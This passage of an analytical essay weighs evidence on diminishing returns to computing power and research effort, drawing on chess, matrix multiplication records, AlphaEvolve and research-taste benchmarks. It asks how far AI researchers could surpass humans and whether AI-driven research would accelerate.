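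The temperature forecasts came from the American weather agency NOAA. The average error of its three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017, while its computing power grew very roughly a hundred-million-fold. For protein folding, Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers from a prediction contest but could estimate computing power for only five programs. The oil data cover BP's exploratory offshore wells. Thompson and colleagues had meant to include three other companies, but two had too few data points, and Chevron's recorded success rate often jumped between 0 and 100% from one year to the next.

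Logarithmic returns to computing power therefore also occur outside games. Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws, in which each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies performance by a fixed factor. These fitted the three practical fields about as well, with exponents between 0.02 and 0.11. The exponent for protein folding was 0.04, which means that doubling the score takes more than 30 million times as much computing power. With exponents this small, it makes little practical difference whether returns are logarithmic or follow a power law.

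### Measures with a maximum

None of the practical measures can improve forever. A protein prediction can't score more than 100, and the best program had scored about 92. At 6.7 points per tenfold increase in computing power, the fitted line passes 100 after a sixteenfold increase. The line for temperature forecasts would reach zero error after another billionfold increase. Forecasts will probably stop improving before then, because small errors in the starting measurements grow into large errors in the forecast.

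The oil figure is the strangest. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 43 percentage points to the success rate of drilling, about a 200-fold increase would raise that rate from 0 to 100%, yet BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. The figure is possible only because Thompson and colleagues also estimated that drilling got harder every year as companies used up the easy sites, which lowered BP's success rate by 14 percentage points a year. Growth in computing power added about 10 points a year, so on these estimates BP's success rate should have fallen. Both numbers come from separating two steady trends in one company's records, so an error in one would change the other.

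So the practical fields show that logarithmic returns occur without an opponent, but not that they occur in work whose results have no maximum. They also don't support the claim that a maximum is close, since the Hex experiments showed that performance can follow the same straight line whether the maximum is near or far.

Drilling has an advantage over the other measures because its unit is close to money. An offshore well costs about $650 million on average, so each dry well a company avoids is worth about as much as the last, whereas Elo points can't be assumed to have equal value.

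### Better methods

Software improved alongside hardware in these fields, so a regression that includes only one of them will attribute most of the combined gain to it. Thompson and colleagues defend a causal reading of their results by pointing to tests within each field. NOAA, for example, can check whether a forecast improves when a calculation runs for twice as long. They add that companies and agencies would not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers that didn't help.

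This is good evidence that computing power helps, but it doesn't confirm the size of the effect. For chess, the size can be checked independently. The team behind Deep Blue expected 200 Elo points from each tenfold increase in speed, and later experiments that varied only a program's computation found similar gains. Much less evidence supports the slopes for proteins and oil.

The scatter around the lines shows roughly how much better methods help. In Go, a program one standard deviation above the line is about 400 points stronger than a typical program with the same computing power, which would need forty times as much to catch up. In chess, the typical program would need about six times as much. Some of the scatter is measurement error, especially in Go, where Thompson and colleagues had to work out ratings from opponents' ranks and the number of handicap stones. But they cite an estimate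 that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on a single ordinary 1994 computer, several years before Deep Blue did so with vastly more computing power.

None of this measures returns to researcher quality, because the records don't include how many programmers worked on each program or how good they were. A sixfold saving in computing power might have taken one exceptional programmer a month or a hundred ordinary ones a decade.

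### Thorstad's argument

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) uses these findings to challenge the idea that self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that, on almost any measure, exponential growth in computing capacity has produced at best linear growth in performance. If so, exponential growth in intelligence would require the underlying capacities to grow even faster.

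He supports this with the example of computer chips. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware capacity, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which he expects many readers to find implausible.

He anticipates the objection that Elo ratings and protein scores are poor measures of intelligence, and invites his opponents to supply better ones that show exponential growth. To the objection that progress looks slow only because each improvement is harder than the last, he answers that this would only move the problem elsewhere. He also considers scaling laws, which relate a language model's prediction error to its size, data and training computation. These are power laws, and he notes that their usual exponents do not give even proportional returns.

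Thorstad's challenge to supply a better measure is hard to meet because neither side has a unit for intelligence that the other has to accept. One candidate is software efficiency, or how little computing power a program needs for a fixed level of performance. It has grown exponentially in several fields. Thorstad could reply that efficiency is an underlying capacity, like chip speed, and not intelligence itself. But his own measures have the same problem of scale as Felten's argument, since steady gains in Elo are exponential gains in the odds of winning.

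Like Felten, Thorstad has to connect the effect of computing power on a program's performance to how fast AI researchers would make progress, and these data don't establish that connection.

### Harder ideas

In a separate argument about research, Thorstad compares it to fishing in a pond, where the first fish are easy to catch and the ones that remain are deeper and warier. He cites drug approvals, which fell from more than forty per billion dollars of research in the 1950s to fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. He also relies on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that research productivity in semiconductors, meaning progress per unit of research effort, fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the same pace only because the industry put far more people and money into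 research.

Thorstad doubts that AI researchers would escape this decline. He grants that they would cope better than humans with the growing stock of knowledge a researcher has to master, but thinks the main cause is "a feature of problems, not agents".

That seems right, but it leaves open how much difference better researchers would make. Falling research productivity shows how results change over time for researchers of roughly constant ability, whereas returns to researcher quality concern the difference between two researchers at the same time. Similarly, two anglers on the same pond both catch less as it empties, but one may still catch ten times as much as the other throughout.

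Progress need not slow down when AI systems do the research, even if research productivity falls. Over those 43 years, chips doubled in capacity about 21 times, while research effort grew eighteen-fold, or just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of capacity, despite the fall in productivity. If every doubling of capacity had also doubled the research effort, as it might if chips did the research, progress would have sped up.

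One reader of Thorstad's paper objected more generally that accelerating growth is compatible with strong diminishing returns. Another reader answered that the paper treats diminishing returns as one of five reasons for doubt, not as a decisive obstacle. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, accepts that software improvements face diminishing returns and asks whether the feedback from better AI researchers would outweigh them.

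### Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research

The five-to-one ratio for chips is an estimate of r, the returns to research effort. Here r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. At r = 2, doubling the input quadruples efficiency. At r = 0.25, doubling efficiency takes sixteen times the input.

The economist Jones, who compared ideas to recipes, proposed the underlying equation in 1995:

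growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ,

where A is efficiency, I is the current research input and θ is a constant. A larger β means that progress gets harder more quickly as efficiency rises. A larger λ means that extra input speeds progress up by more. The returns to research effort are r = λ/β.

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling the systems' efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those computers can run. When r is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the greater difficulty, so progress accelerates. When r is below 1, progress slows down. But no positive value of r implies a ceiling. Even with r = 0.25, efficiency grows without limit, so the equation can describe diminishing returns but can't be used to detect a maximum.

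The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input, as in the chip example. This is reliable when both have grown exponentially for a long time. Between 1948 and 2014, American productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, which gives an r of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues estimated 0.32.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, re-analysed these data with a statistical model that allows for random variation. They got about 0.25, but research input and productivity rose almost in step, so 67 years of data contain only about as much information as three independent years for separating λ from β. They couldn't rule out that the measured research had no effect on productivity. In their view, this strengthens an earlier criticism by Guzey and colleagues that the findings change under other reasonable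 measures of research input, especially for computer chips. The figure of five for chips deserves the same caution.

### Research on Stockfish

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho wrote their paper at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and were mainly interested in software. Their best data came from the development of Stockfish between 2013 and 2024. They measured research input by the number of tests a day on Fishtest, the network of computers on which developers try out proposed changes. Their output data were 255 measurements of how much stronger the program had become.

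They first had to convert Elo gains into efficiency. A major contributor to Stockfish advised them to treat a gain of ΔE points as multiplying efficiency by e^(ΔE/143), so about 99 points count as a doubling. This is because doubling the program's thinking time also gains about 99 points, so a new version that is stronger by that amount can match the old one in half the time.

Converting Elo gains into efficiency gains removes the effect of logarithmic returns to computing power, so steady gains in Elo become exponential growth in efficiency. A program can therefore have logarithmic returns to computing power while the research that improves it has high returns. The argument from games relies on the returns to computing power as evidence about the returns to research.

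The best fit was λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48. Doubling the number of daily tests speeds up progress by about 31%, while each doubling of efficiency slows it by about 28% if the number of tests stays the same. Together these give r = 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the same values held for AI systems doing their own research on fixed hardware, each doubling of efficiency would slow its growth by about 6%. After a thousandfold improvement, it would still be growing at more than half its original rate.

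Dividing the growth rates gives a much higher r of 2.4, since efficiency grew by 55% a year and tests by 23%. Erdil and colleagues trust the lower figure, because the conditions for simply dividing the rates don't hold here. They found good statistical evidence that tests affect progress (p = 0.004), unlike the evidence for research input in the whole economy. But volunteers and developers may run more tests when a line of work looks promising, which would bias the result, and the researchers had no way to correct for this.

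The estimate of r is also sensitive to how Elo gains are converted into efficiency gains. If a doubling of computation adds fewer Elo points, the same gain in Elo represents a larger gain in efficiency, and r rises in proportion. With the historical figure of 242 points per tenfold increase, a doubling adds 73 points and r becomes 1.12. The figure of 99 points per doubling suits matches between versions of Stockfish better, but a fairly small error in it would move r across the threshold.

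The ceiling in chess could cause such an error. Extra search gains fewer rating points as programs get stronger and draw more often, so a fixed conversion from rating points to efficiency understates recent progress. For example, Stockfish's developers reported at least a sixfold gain in analysis speed between versions 14 and 17, but converting the program's rating gain in the Computer Chess Index series gives an efficiency gain of only 1.5 to 2.2 times. Erdil and colleagues used the developers' match results instead of that series, so the mismatch in their data may be smaller, but any such mismatch makes r for chess look lower than it is.

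### Chess against other software

Critics who say games understate the returns to research might expect chess to have a lower r than other software. Erdil and colleagues estimated r for four other fields, measuring research input by the number of people who published papers on each. The table also includes the American economy. The ranges for chess and the economy are approximate, and the economy's range assumes that more research raises productivity.

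| Field | Estimate of r | 90% range | Ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 | 2.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| American economy | 0.25 | 0.16–0.34 | 0.27 |

Chess has the lowest estimate of the five kinds of software in the main column, but the second highest in the last column, which treats every field the same way. Its low rank in the main column comes from a method that needs frequent data, which was available only for chess and the economy. For the other four kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues started from a very wide range of possible values, centred on r = 1, and updated it using a single average growth rate.

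The estimates also measure research input differently, with Fishtest's based on the number of experiments and the others on the number of authors. The figure for SAT solvers, programs that determine whether a logical formula can be true, has weak support. Erdil and colleagues assumed that efficiency had doubled every two years, based on a statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

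Even if the estimates are taken at face value, the order of the fields doesn't fit the objection. A SAT solver can only answer yes or no, and a correct answer can't be improved. A linear programming problem, such as finding the cheapest way to supply a set of shops, usually has an exact best value. Both fields have fixed best results, as chess does, yet one of them has the highest estimate of all. The economy, where no rule fixes a best result, has by far the lowest.

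A likely reason is that improving a chess program is a different problem from playing chess. Even after a program plays perfectly, engineers can still reduce the computation it needs to find the same moves. Those reductions have limits too, but the limits don't depend on the result of a perfect game. So r for chess is evidence about a software engineering problem with a fixed objective, and the ceiling on play affects r mainly through the conversion from Elo.

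Epoch AI's essay on these results, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, gives the most weight to Stockfish because the data for it are the best. It calls the Stockfish result weak evidence against accelerating progress if AI research resembles work on chess engines. It also says that none of the estimates is statistically significantly different from 1, although the range for SAT solvers lies wholly above 1. Overall, the essay considers it very plausible that r exceeds 1 in software.

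### Estimates for AI research

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, added language models to the list. Using the number of papers as the research input, they found central estimates above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with the highest for language models. The uncertainty was large, and Ho and Whitfill doubted their measure because counting only papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as a computer vision technique that made deep language models easier to train.

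They therefore tried a measure based on OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. Each year, its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models roughly tripled. They gave computing two-thirds of the weight, to match its estimated share of research spending. On those figures, r is about 0.96.

This estimate includes growth in both computing and staff, but an AI system that replaces human researchers would add only labour. In the simplest model, r then falls by two-thirds, to about 0.3. The same correction brings all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1. The correction would be even larger if labour couldn't replace experiments at all. Epoch AI raised the same concern in an earlier essay, noting that software and hardware have improved at similar rates, perhaps because researchers need better hardware to try more complex ideas.

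Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how far labour can replace computing, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, labour and computing were substitutes, so more researchers could make up for a shortage of computers. A second model, which accounted for the rising cost of experiments on the largest systems, gave the opposite result. The size of the correction is therefore unknown.

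Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives r a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and a median of 1.2, after adjusting for computing bottlenecks and for AI systems becoming smarter as well as more numerous. It estimates a probability of about 60% that progress would accelerate after full automation, at least initially. Spreading r evenly over the range on a logarithmic scale gives a similar probability, so the estimate mostly reflects how wide the range is. The model includes the distance to the limits of software as a separate quantity, so it separates the effect of diminishing returns from the effect of a ceiling.

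The Stockfish estimate is hard to apply to this debate because it measures research input by the number of tests, which require computing power. A million AI programmers with the same test machines could propose far more changes to Stockfish, but they couldn't run more tests. They could, however, propose better changes. If a larger share of the proposals worked, progress per test would rise. In Jones's equation, this would appear as a larger θ, which Erdil and colleagues treated as constant.

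Later work has questioned the equation. Ho and Whitfill point out that it predicts almost immediate, unlimited progress if the number of researchers becomes large enough, even though experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the economist Phil Trammell argued in July 2026 that progress may depend on how well millions of automated researchers can divide their work and combine the results. Such a limit would hold back larger teams but increase the value of more capable researchers, who can achieve more without splitting the work.

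Ho and Whitfill also note that most models of an intelligence explosion increase the number of AI researchers, while most people imagine the researchers becoming smarter. Unlimited copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would add little to research. Nobody knows whether a researcher twice as intelligent is worth two colleagues or two hundred. Adjusting for intelligence could raise r, because ability is so valuable, or lower it, because intelligence has grown more slowly than efficiency.

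Data on human researchers mix the effects of number and quality. When a field expands, its newest recruits may be less able than the people already in it, so part of the apparent fall in returns to more researchers may be a fall in their average ability. In a discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, one participant used this to argue that copies of an AI researcher would do better than extra human staff. If a company's best engineer is Ava, each new hire is likely to be less like her than the last, but every digital copy of her would be equally good. Another participant agreed that a few copies would raise output in proportion, but expected diminishing returns after that. Both were comparing different numbers of Avas, and neither considered how much the company would gain from one much better engineer.

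## AI systems working on research problems

Growth rates can't separate the effect of a better researcher from the effect of a larger team. Comparing people and AI systems on the same research problem comes closer to separating them. This comparison is easiest when someone has turned the problem into a game.

### Matrix multiplication as a game

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. One entry of the answer, for example, is a₂₁b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₁. Strassen calculated it as

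(a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁ + a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁).

This still takes two multiplications, but he could reuse both products in other entries of the answer. The saving grows for larger matrices because the method also works when the entries are themselves matrices. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using the method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. The extra additions matter less, since adding large matrices takes much less computation than multiplying them.

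In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned the search for such algorithms into a one-player puzzle called TensorGame. The board is a three-dimensional grid of numbers, with one axis each for the entries of the first matrix, the second matrix and the answer. A cell starts at 1 if the product of its entries from the first two matrices is one of the terms added up to give its entry of the answer, and at 0 otherwise. For 2×2 matrices, the board starts with eight 1s.

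Each move is one multiplication. The player chooses a combination of entries from the first matrix, a combination from the second, and the entries of the answer that will use the product. The program then subtracts that product's contribution from the grid. When every cell is 0, the chosen multiplications form a correct method. The usual method takes eight moves because it removes the eight 1s one at a time, while Strassen's takes seven.

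The player loses a point for every move, so the method with the fewest multiplications scores best. A player who runs out of moves loses extra points, based on an upper bound on how many more moves the remaining grid would need. The rules therefore set a best possible score, as they do in chess, but for most matrix sizes nobody knows what it is.

DeepMind's program for this game, AlphaTensor, used the AlphaZero method of learning from its own games. At most sizes it had more than a trillion possible moves, compared with hundreds in chess or Go. Clearing a grid is hard, but it is easy to make a grid with a known solution by choosing moves at random and adding up their contributions. The researchers also trained AlphaTensor on puzzles made this way.

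AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's method. It also found a method for 4×4 matrices that uses 47 multiplications, two fewer than Strassen's, but works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, it cut the number of multiplications used to multiply a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76. Fawzi and colleagues combined its methods for small matrices to improve the record for more than 70 sizes.

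### Later records

AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system, revises computer programs instead of playing TensorGame. Language models propose changes to a program, a second program scores the result, and the system bases its next proposals on the best versions so far (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). For matrix multiplication, the researchers gave it a standard program that searches for multiplication methods as a starting point, and AlphaEvolve rewrote that program.

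The rewritten programs beat the best known results for 14 matrix sizes, including 4×4, where the number of multiplications fell from 49 to 48. This was the first improvement on Strassen's method for ordinary numbers in 56 years. The new method used complex numbers. AlphaTensor could not have found it because the rules of TensorGame allowed only real coefficients from a small set, a restriction that was not part of the research problem.

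Each of the 14 improvements saves only 1.3% to 4.5% of the multiplications, but the savings compound for larger matrices. A 4,096×4,096 matrix can be split into a 4×4 grid of blocks six times, so a 2% saving at each level adds up to about 12%.

They also don't cleanly measure how far AI exceeds human researchers, because computer searches had set at least five of the 14 earlier records. New records don't require AI either. In a flip-graph search, a program starts from a correct method and takes a random walk through other correct methods. At each step, it picks two products that share a factor and rearranges them so that their total stays the same. Now and then two products become similar enough to merge, which saves a multiplication. *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (2026) reports that such a search found a new method for multiplying a 4×4 matrix by a 4×10 matrix, with 115 multiplications.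 Some of the improvements that people hadn't found were evidently available to anyone with enough computing power and a good search method, so finding them is weak evidence about returns to researcher quality.

AlphaEvolve has also worked on multiplying very large matrices, where mathematicians study how fast the number of multiplications grows with matrix size. For n×n matrices, the usual method needs a number of multiplications proportional to n³, and Strassen's method lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. The exponent can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve repeatedly rewrote a program that takes about five hours to calculate an upper bound on the exponent. A separate program then confirmed the improved bound in exact arithmetic. People supplied the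 mathematical framework and the number to minimise.

### Two records that lasted fifty years

In 1976 Julian Laderman found a way to multiply 3×3 matrices with 23 multiplications instead of the usual 27. AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve both matched that number but did not beat it.

*The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (Tomar, 2026) proves that multiplying two 3x3 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2 requires at least 23 multiplications. The proof assumes, for contradiction, that a method with 22 exists. Each multiplication uses some combination of entries from the first matrix, and Tomar listed every set of 22 combinations that could meet certain necessary conditions, treating sets that differ only by a symmetry as the same. An exhaustive computer search showed that none of the more than 75 million sets on the list extends to a complete method.

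The same limit applies to methods for ordinary numbers that use whole-number coefficients, because replacing each coefficient with its remainder after division by 2 turns such a method into one for arithmetic modulo 2 with no more multiplications. No method for this version of the problem can therefore use fewer multiplications than Laderman's, so the headroom is zero, as in tic-tac-toe.

The proof was the last in a rapid series of improvements to the lower bound, which had stood at 19 since 2003. In 2026 several groups raised the bound for arithmetic modulo 2 to 20 and then 21. *Lower Bound of 22 for 3x3 Matrix Multiplication over the Integers* (Rudich and Rousseau, 2026) then reached 22, and Tomar reached 23. The minimum number of multiplications is still unknown when the coefficients can be fractions, but *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (Perminov, 2026) puts it between 21 and 23.

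Strassen's 49 and Laderman's 23 each stood for about half a century, despite many attempts to improve them. For arithmetic modulo 2, Strassen's 49 turned out to be two multiplications more than necessary, while Laderman's 23 was optimal. A long period without progress therefore can't show that a field has reached its ceiling.

The table compares the best methods with the proven lower bounds. The bound for 4×4 matrices comes from the same 2003 result that gave 19 for 3×3 matrices. Markus Bläser proved that multiplying two n×n matrices takes at least 2n² + n − 2 multiplications when n is 3 or more. The bound for 8×8 matrices comes from *Matrix multiplication algorithms from group orbits* (2016).

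| Matrices | Proven lower bound | Best known method | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 7 | 7 | none |
| 3×3, whole-number coefficients | 23 | 23 | none |
| 3×3, fractions allowed | 21 | 23 | 9% |
| 4×4 | 34 | 48 | 29% |
| 8×8 | 136 | 336 | 60% |

The number of multiplications that could be saved grows with the size of the matrices, much as a larger Hex board leaves more room between random and perfect play. But a wide gap between the best known method and the proven lower bound may only mean that lower bounds are hard to prove. For 4×4 matrices, the minimum could be from 34 to 48 multiplications. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists finding a method with 47 as an unsolved problem and notes that few people believe 48 is the best possible.

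Research on 3×3 matrices also continued after the minimum number of multiplications was reached, as researchers worked on reducing the number of additions. Laderman's method used 98 additions, which later researchers cut to 62. They got down to 55 by starting from other methods with 23 multiplications, according to Perminov, whose own collection contains 62,029 such methods. Fawzi and colleagues made a similar switch when they rewarded AlphaTensor for speed on particular hardware rather than for using few multiplications, and it found methods that ran faster than human-designed ones.

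### Small gains on old problems

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems in other areas of mathematics, such as packing shapes as tightly as possible. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. In the nine examples for which they show both the old and new values, the values changed by between 0.0005% and 1.5%.

These numbers could support the view that superhuman researchers would add little. Mathematicians had worked on many of the problems for decades, and a system that can run nonstop still changed most of the results by less than 1%. Novikov and colleagues think many of the results it only matched were already optimal.

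However, the percentages depend on the scale, as ratings do. If the best possible value of some quantity is 0.38092 and the record stands at 0.380926, an improvement of 0.000002 closes a third of the gap. Without knowing the optimum, nobody can tell whether AlphaEvolve closed most of the remaining gap or almost none of it. People had also already worked hard on these problems, so they probably have less room for improvement than a typical research problem. In 2025 AlphaEvolve ran on Gemini 2.0, which newer models have long since surpassed, so its results are a lower limit on what such a system could do.

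### Who writes the scoring rule

Every problem in this group came with a way to score answers automatically. Novikov and colleagues call this both an advantage and a limitation, since it rules out tasks that need manual experiments. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) says that the user typically provides the scoring program.

Choosing the constraints and rewards can be much of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months with AlphaEvolve finding out which ones would lead it to valid solutions. They often learned what they should have asked for only when they saw the first results. A critic of the matrix results similarly asked how much experience and experimentation it had taken to find settings that worked, and how well the system would do without them.

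Even a problem with a fixed objective may begin with open-ended research, in which people work out what the objective should be. Strassen's question was unusually easy to hand over to a program because it already had a natural measure, the number of multiplications.

### Faster training code

Unlike the number of multiplications, which can't fall below some minimum, the speed of a program seems to have no limit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asks each new model to speed up a piece of code for training AI. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), it says that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Its models made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

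On this scale the models went from slightly below the human benchmark to 13 times the benchmark in eleven months. Their lead looks smaller on other scales. The person's fourfold speed-up removed 75% of the running time and the best model's 52-fold speed-up removed 98%, a difference of 23 percentage points. Measured in doublings of speed, the person's result was 2 and the best model's was 5.7, almost three times as many. Doublings are probably the fairest unit here, because economists use them to measure research efficiency.

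The possible speedup has a ceiling, because the calculations must take some time on any given computer. The ceiling is higher if the original code was more wasteful. A 52-fold speedup of badly written code may be easier to achieve than a twofold speedup of code that experts have already tuned.

The human figure isn't an upper limit either, because it shows what a person does in a working day. A specialist with a month might achieve a speed-up far greater than four times. In the programming contest that Liu and colleagues reconstructed, the best people kept improving for days after the AI systems had levelled off. A fair comparison would plot the speed-up against time or cost for both. Anthropic also designed the task and tested its own models on it, so the result would be more convincing if others repeated it independently.

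The figure also leaves out everything else in a research project. Suppose a project spends half its time running this code and half on other work that doesn't get faster. A fourfold speed-up of the code makes the whole project 1.6 times as fast, and a 52-fold speed-up makes it 1.96 times as fast. Even infinitely fast code would only double the project's speed, so the person who achieved the fourfold speed-up already got 60% of the possible gain. The other parts of research can therefore limit the benefit of large gains on one part, and how much this matters depends on how many of those other parts AI systems can also speed up.

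The same kind of work can also improve AI systems. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve found ways to speed up the training of the language models it runs on.

### Proofs and papers

A mathematical proof is either valid or not, but it has no score, and its value depends on the theorem. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

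Lean can verify that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but mathematicians still have to decide whether the formal statement captures the question they cared about and whether the answer matters. Judging hundreds of papers this way will take them much longer than the first days after the release. The count of 722 is a poor guide to value if a few results are worth far more than the rest.

The division of work between human and AI is clearer in Tomar's proof. Tomar credits AI tools with "central technical contributions", including the plan of the proof, the search programs and the Lean versions. Tomar alone chose the question. It had been famous for fifty years, so choosing it took little research taste, but seeing that it had become solvable took judgement.

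Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested a larger share of the research process in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The papers' original authors judged the agents' results and rejected both. The researchers repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

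Two cases are too few to establish a success rate. The judges knew the questions better than anyone, but they may have been harder to satisfy because they had already answered those questions their own way. The study is still useful because it separates two skills that the training-code task combines. Writing and running the code no longer held the agents back, but they fell short at turning that work into a result experts would accept.

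### Judging research proposals

Research taste is hard to test because few people agree on which choices show good taste. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to measure one part of it, the ability to tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better.

The study began with 93 proposals by participants in an Anthropic research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred what question might have prompted each one. The team kept some of these questions and added their own, for a total of 45. Opus 4.6 then wrote three new proposals for each question, 135 in all. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each proposal, four of them gave separate scores, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

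The task is hard. In the first round of scoring, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, researchers from the other pair agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for revised preferences in which the researcher felt strongly confident. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals and uses only confident preferences in which the two scores differed by at least 2 points. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with 77% of these preferences.

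The best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%. Nearly all the other models agreed with close enough to 50% that they might have been guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which do very well on tests of practical work.

Even Fable 5's result may be partly luck. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if each had guessed at random on all 92 pairs, the best would have scored about 60% on average. This calculation overstates the role of luck, because each model judged every pair several times and the researchers averaged the results. Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, which random guessing would not explain.

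Part of the gap between models and people comes from the test's design. The researchers who scored the proposals were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. The models were given the same instructions but often focused on this anyway. On the 74 pairs where the two proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69% of the time. Its overall score implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. That is worse than guessing, so it was probably applying a different standard consistently on those 18 pairs. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' average score on those pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

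The choice of test pairs also favors the human score, because the test includes only pairs on which one researcher had a strong and clear preference, and other researchers are more likely to share such preferences. On the unfiltered first scores, people agreed with each other less often than Fable 5 agreed with the final answers, although the two figures come from different sets of pairs.

A more basic limitation is that the test's right answers are the experts' opinions. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have produced more. A model that judged research better than the experts would be marked wrong whenever it disagreed with them, so the test can show whether models have caught up with experts but not how far they could surpass them.

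The designers of an earlier test used outcomes instead, ranking 38 papers from early 2024 on training language models by how quickly other papers cited them over 15 months. They then gave three leading models of late 2025 short descriptions of the ideas in two papers at a time and asked which idea was better. All three did poorly, and longer descriptions hardly helped. Citations are a flawed measure because they also reflect fashion and the authors' fame. No human experts took the test, so it's unclear whether the models were worse than people or the short descriptions didn't contain the answer.

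### A ceiling or a missing signal

Across these examples, AI systems are furthest ahead of people where a program can score the result, and behind them where experts have to judge it. But the examples also differ in other ways. Strassen worked by hand in 1969, while the researchers in the TASTE experiment were competing with current models in their own field. Developers also tend to apply AI to problems where a program can score the results, so any successes elsewhere would be harder to find.

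If the pattern is real, a limit on how good research can be doesn't explain it, because that limit would apply to people as well as models, and people do better on these tasks.

A lack of training signal explains the pattern better. AlphaTensor could generate as many puzzles as it needed and received an exact score after every game. In the study by Baig and colleagues, researchers spent about 90 hours scoring and discussing proposals, based on the time allotted, and produced only 92 usable comparisons. The real outcome of a research project can take months to appear and depends partly on luck.

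Baig and colleagues also gave the models some of the researchers' earlier preferences as examples. This helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Opus 5, and the models often drew crude lessons, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A handful of examples in a prompt is a much weaker signal than training on thousands, so the experiment doesn't rule out the explanation. But it suggests that simply showing the models what experts prefer won't give them good judgement.

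People lack this signal too. A chess player can play thousands of games and learn the result of each within hours, while a scientist may complete a few dozen projects in a career and rarely learns what the rejected projects would have achieved. Human research taste might therefore be much further from the best possible than human chess is, and an AI system that could practise on many small projects would then have a lot of room to do better. The low agreement between researchers fits this view.

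The evidence also fits a less hopeful view. Nobody may be able to predict from a proposal how a project will turn out, because the answer depends on facts that only the research can reveal. Even very capable researchers could then predict outcomes only to a limited degree, although better researchers could still gain by running experiments with fewer resources and learning more from them. One could test which view is right by carrying out both proposals in each pair, comparing the results, and checking how well people and models had predicted the winner.

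## Estimates of how far researchers could surpass humans

Forecasters of AI progress can't wait for an experiment like that. To predict what happens once AI systems do AI research, they have to choose a number for how much better than people those systems could become at it. They usually also have to choose a point where the improvement stops.

### Research taste as a number

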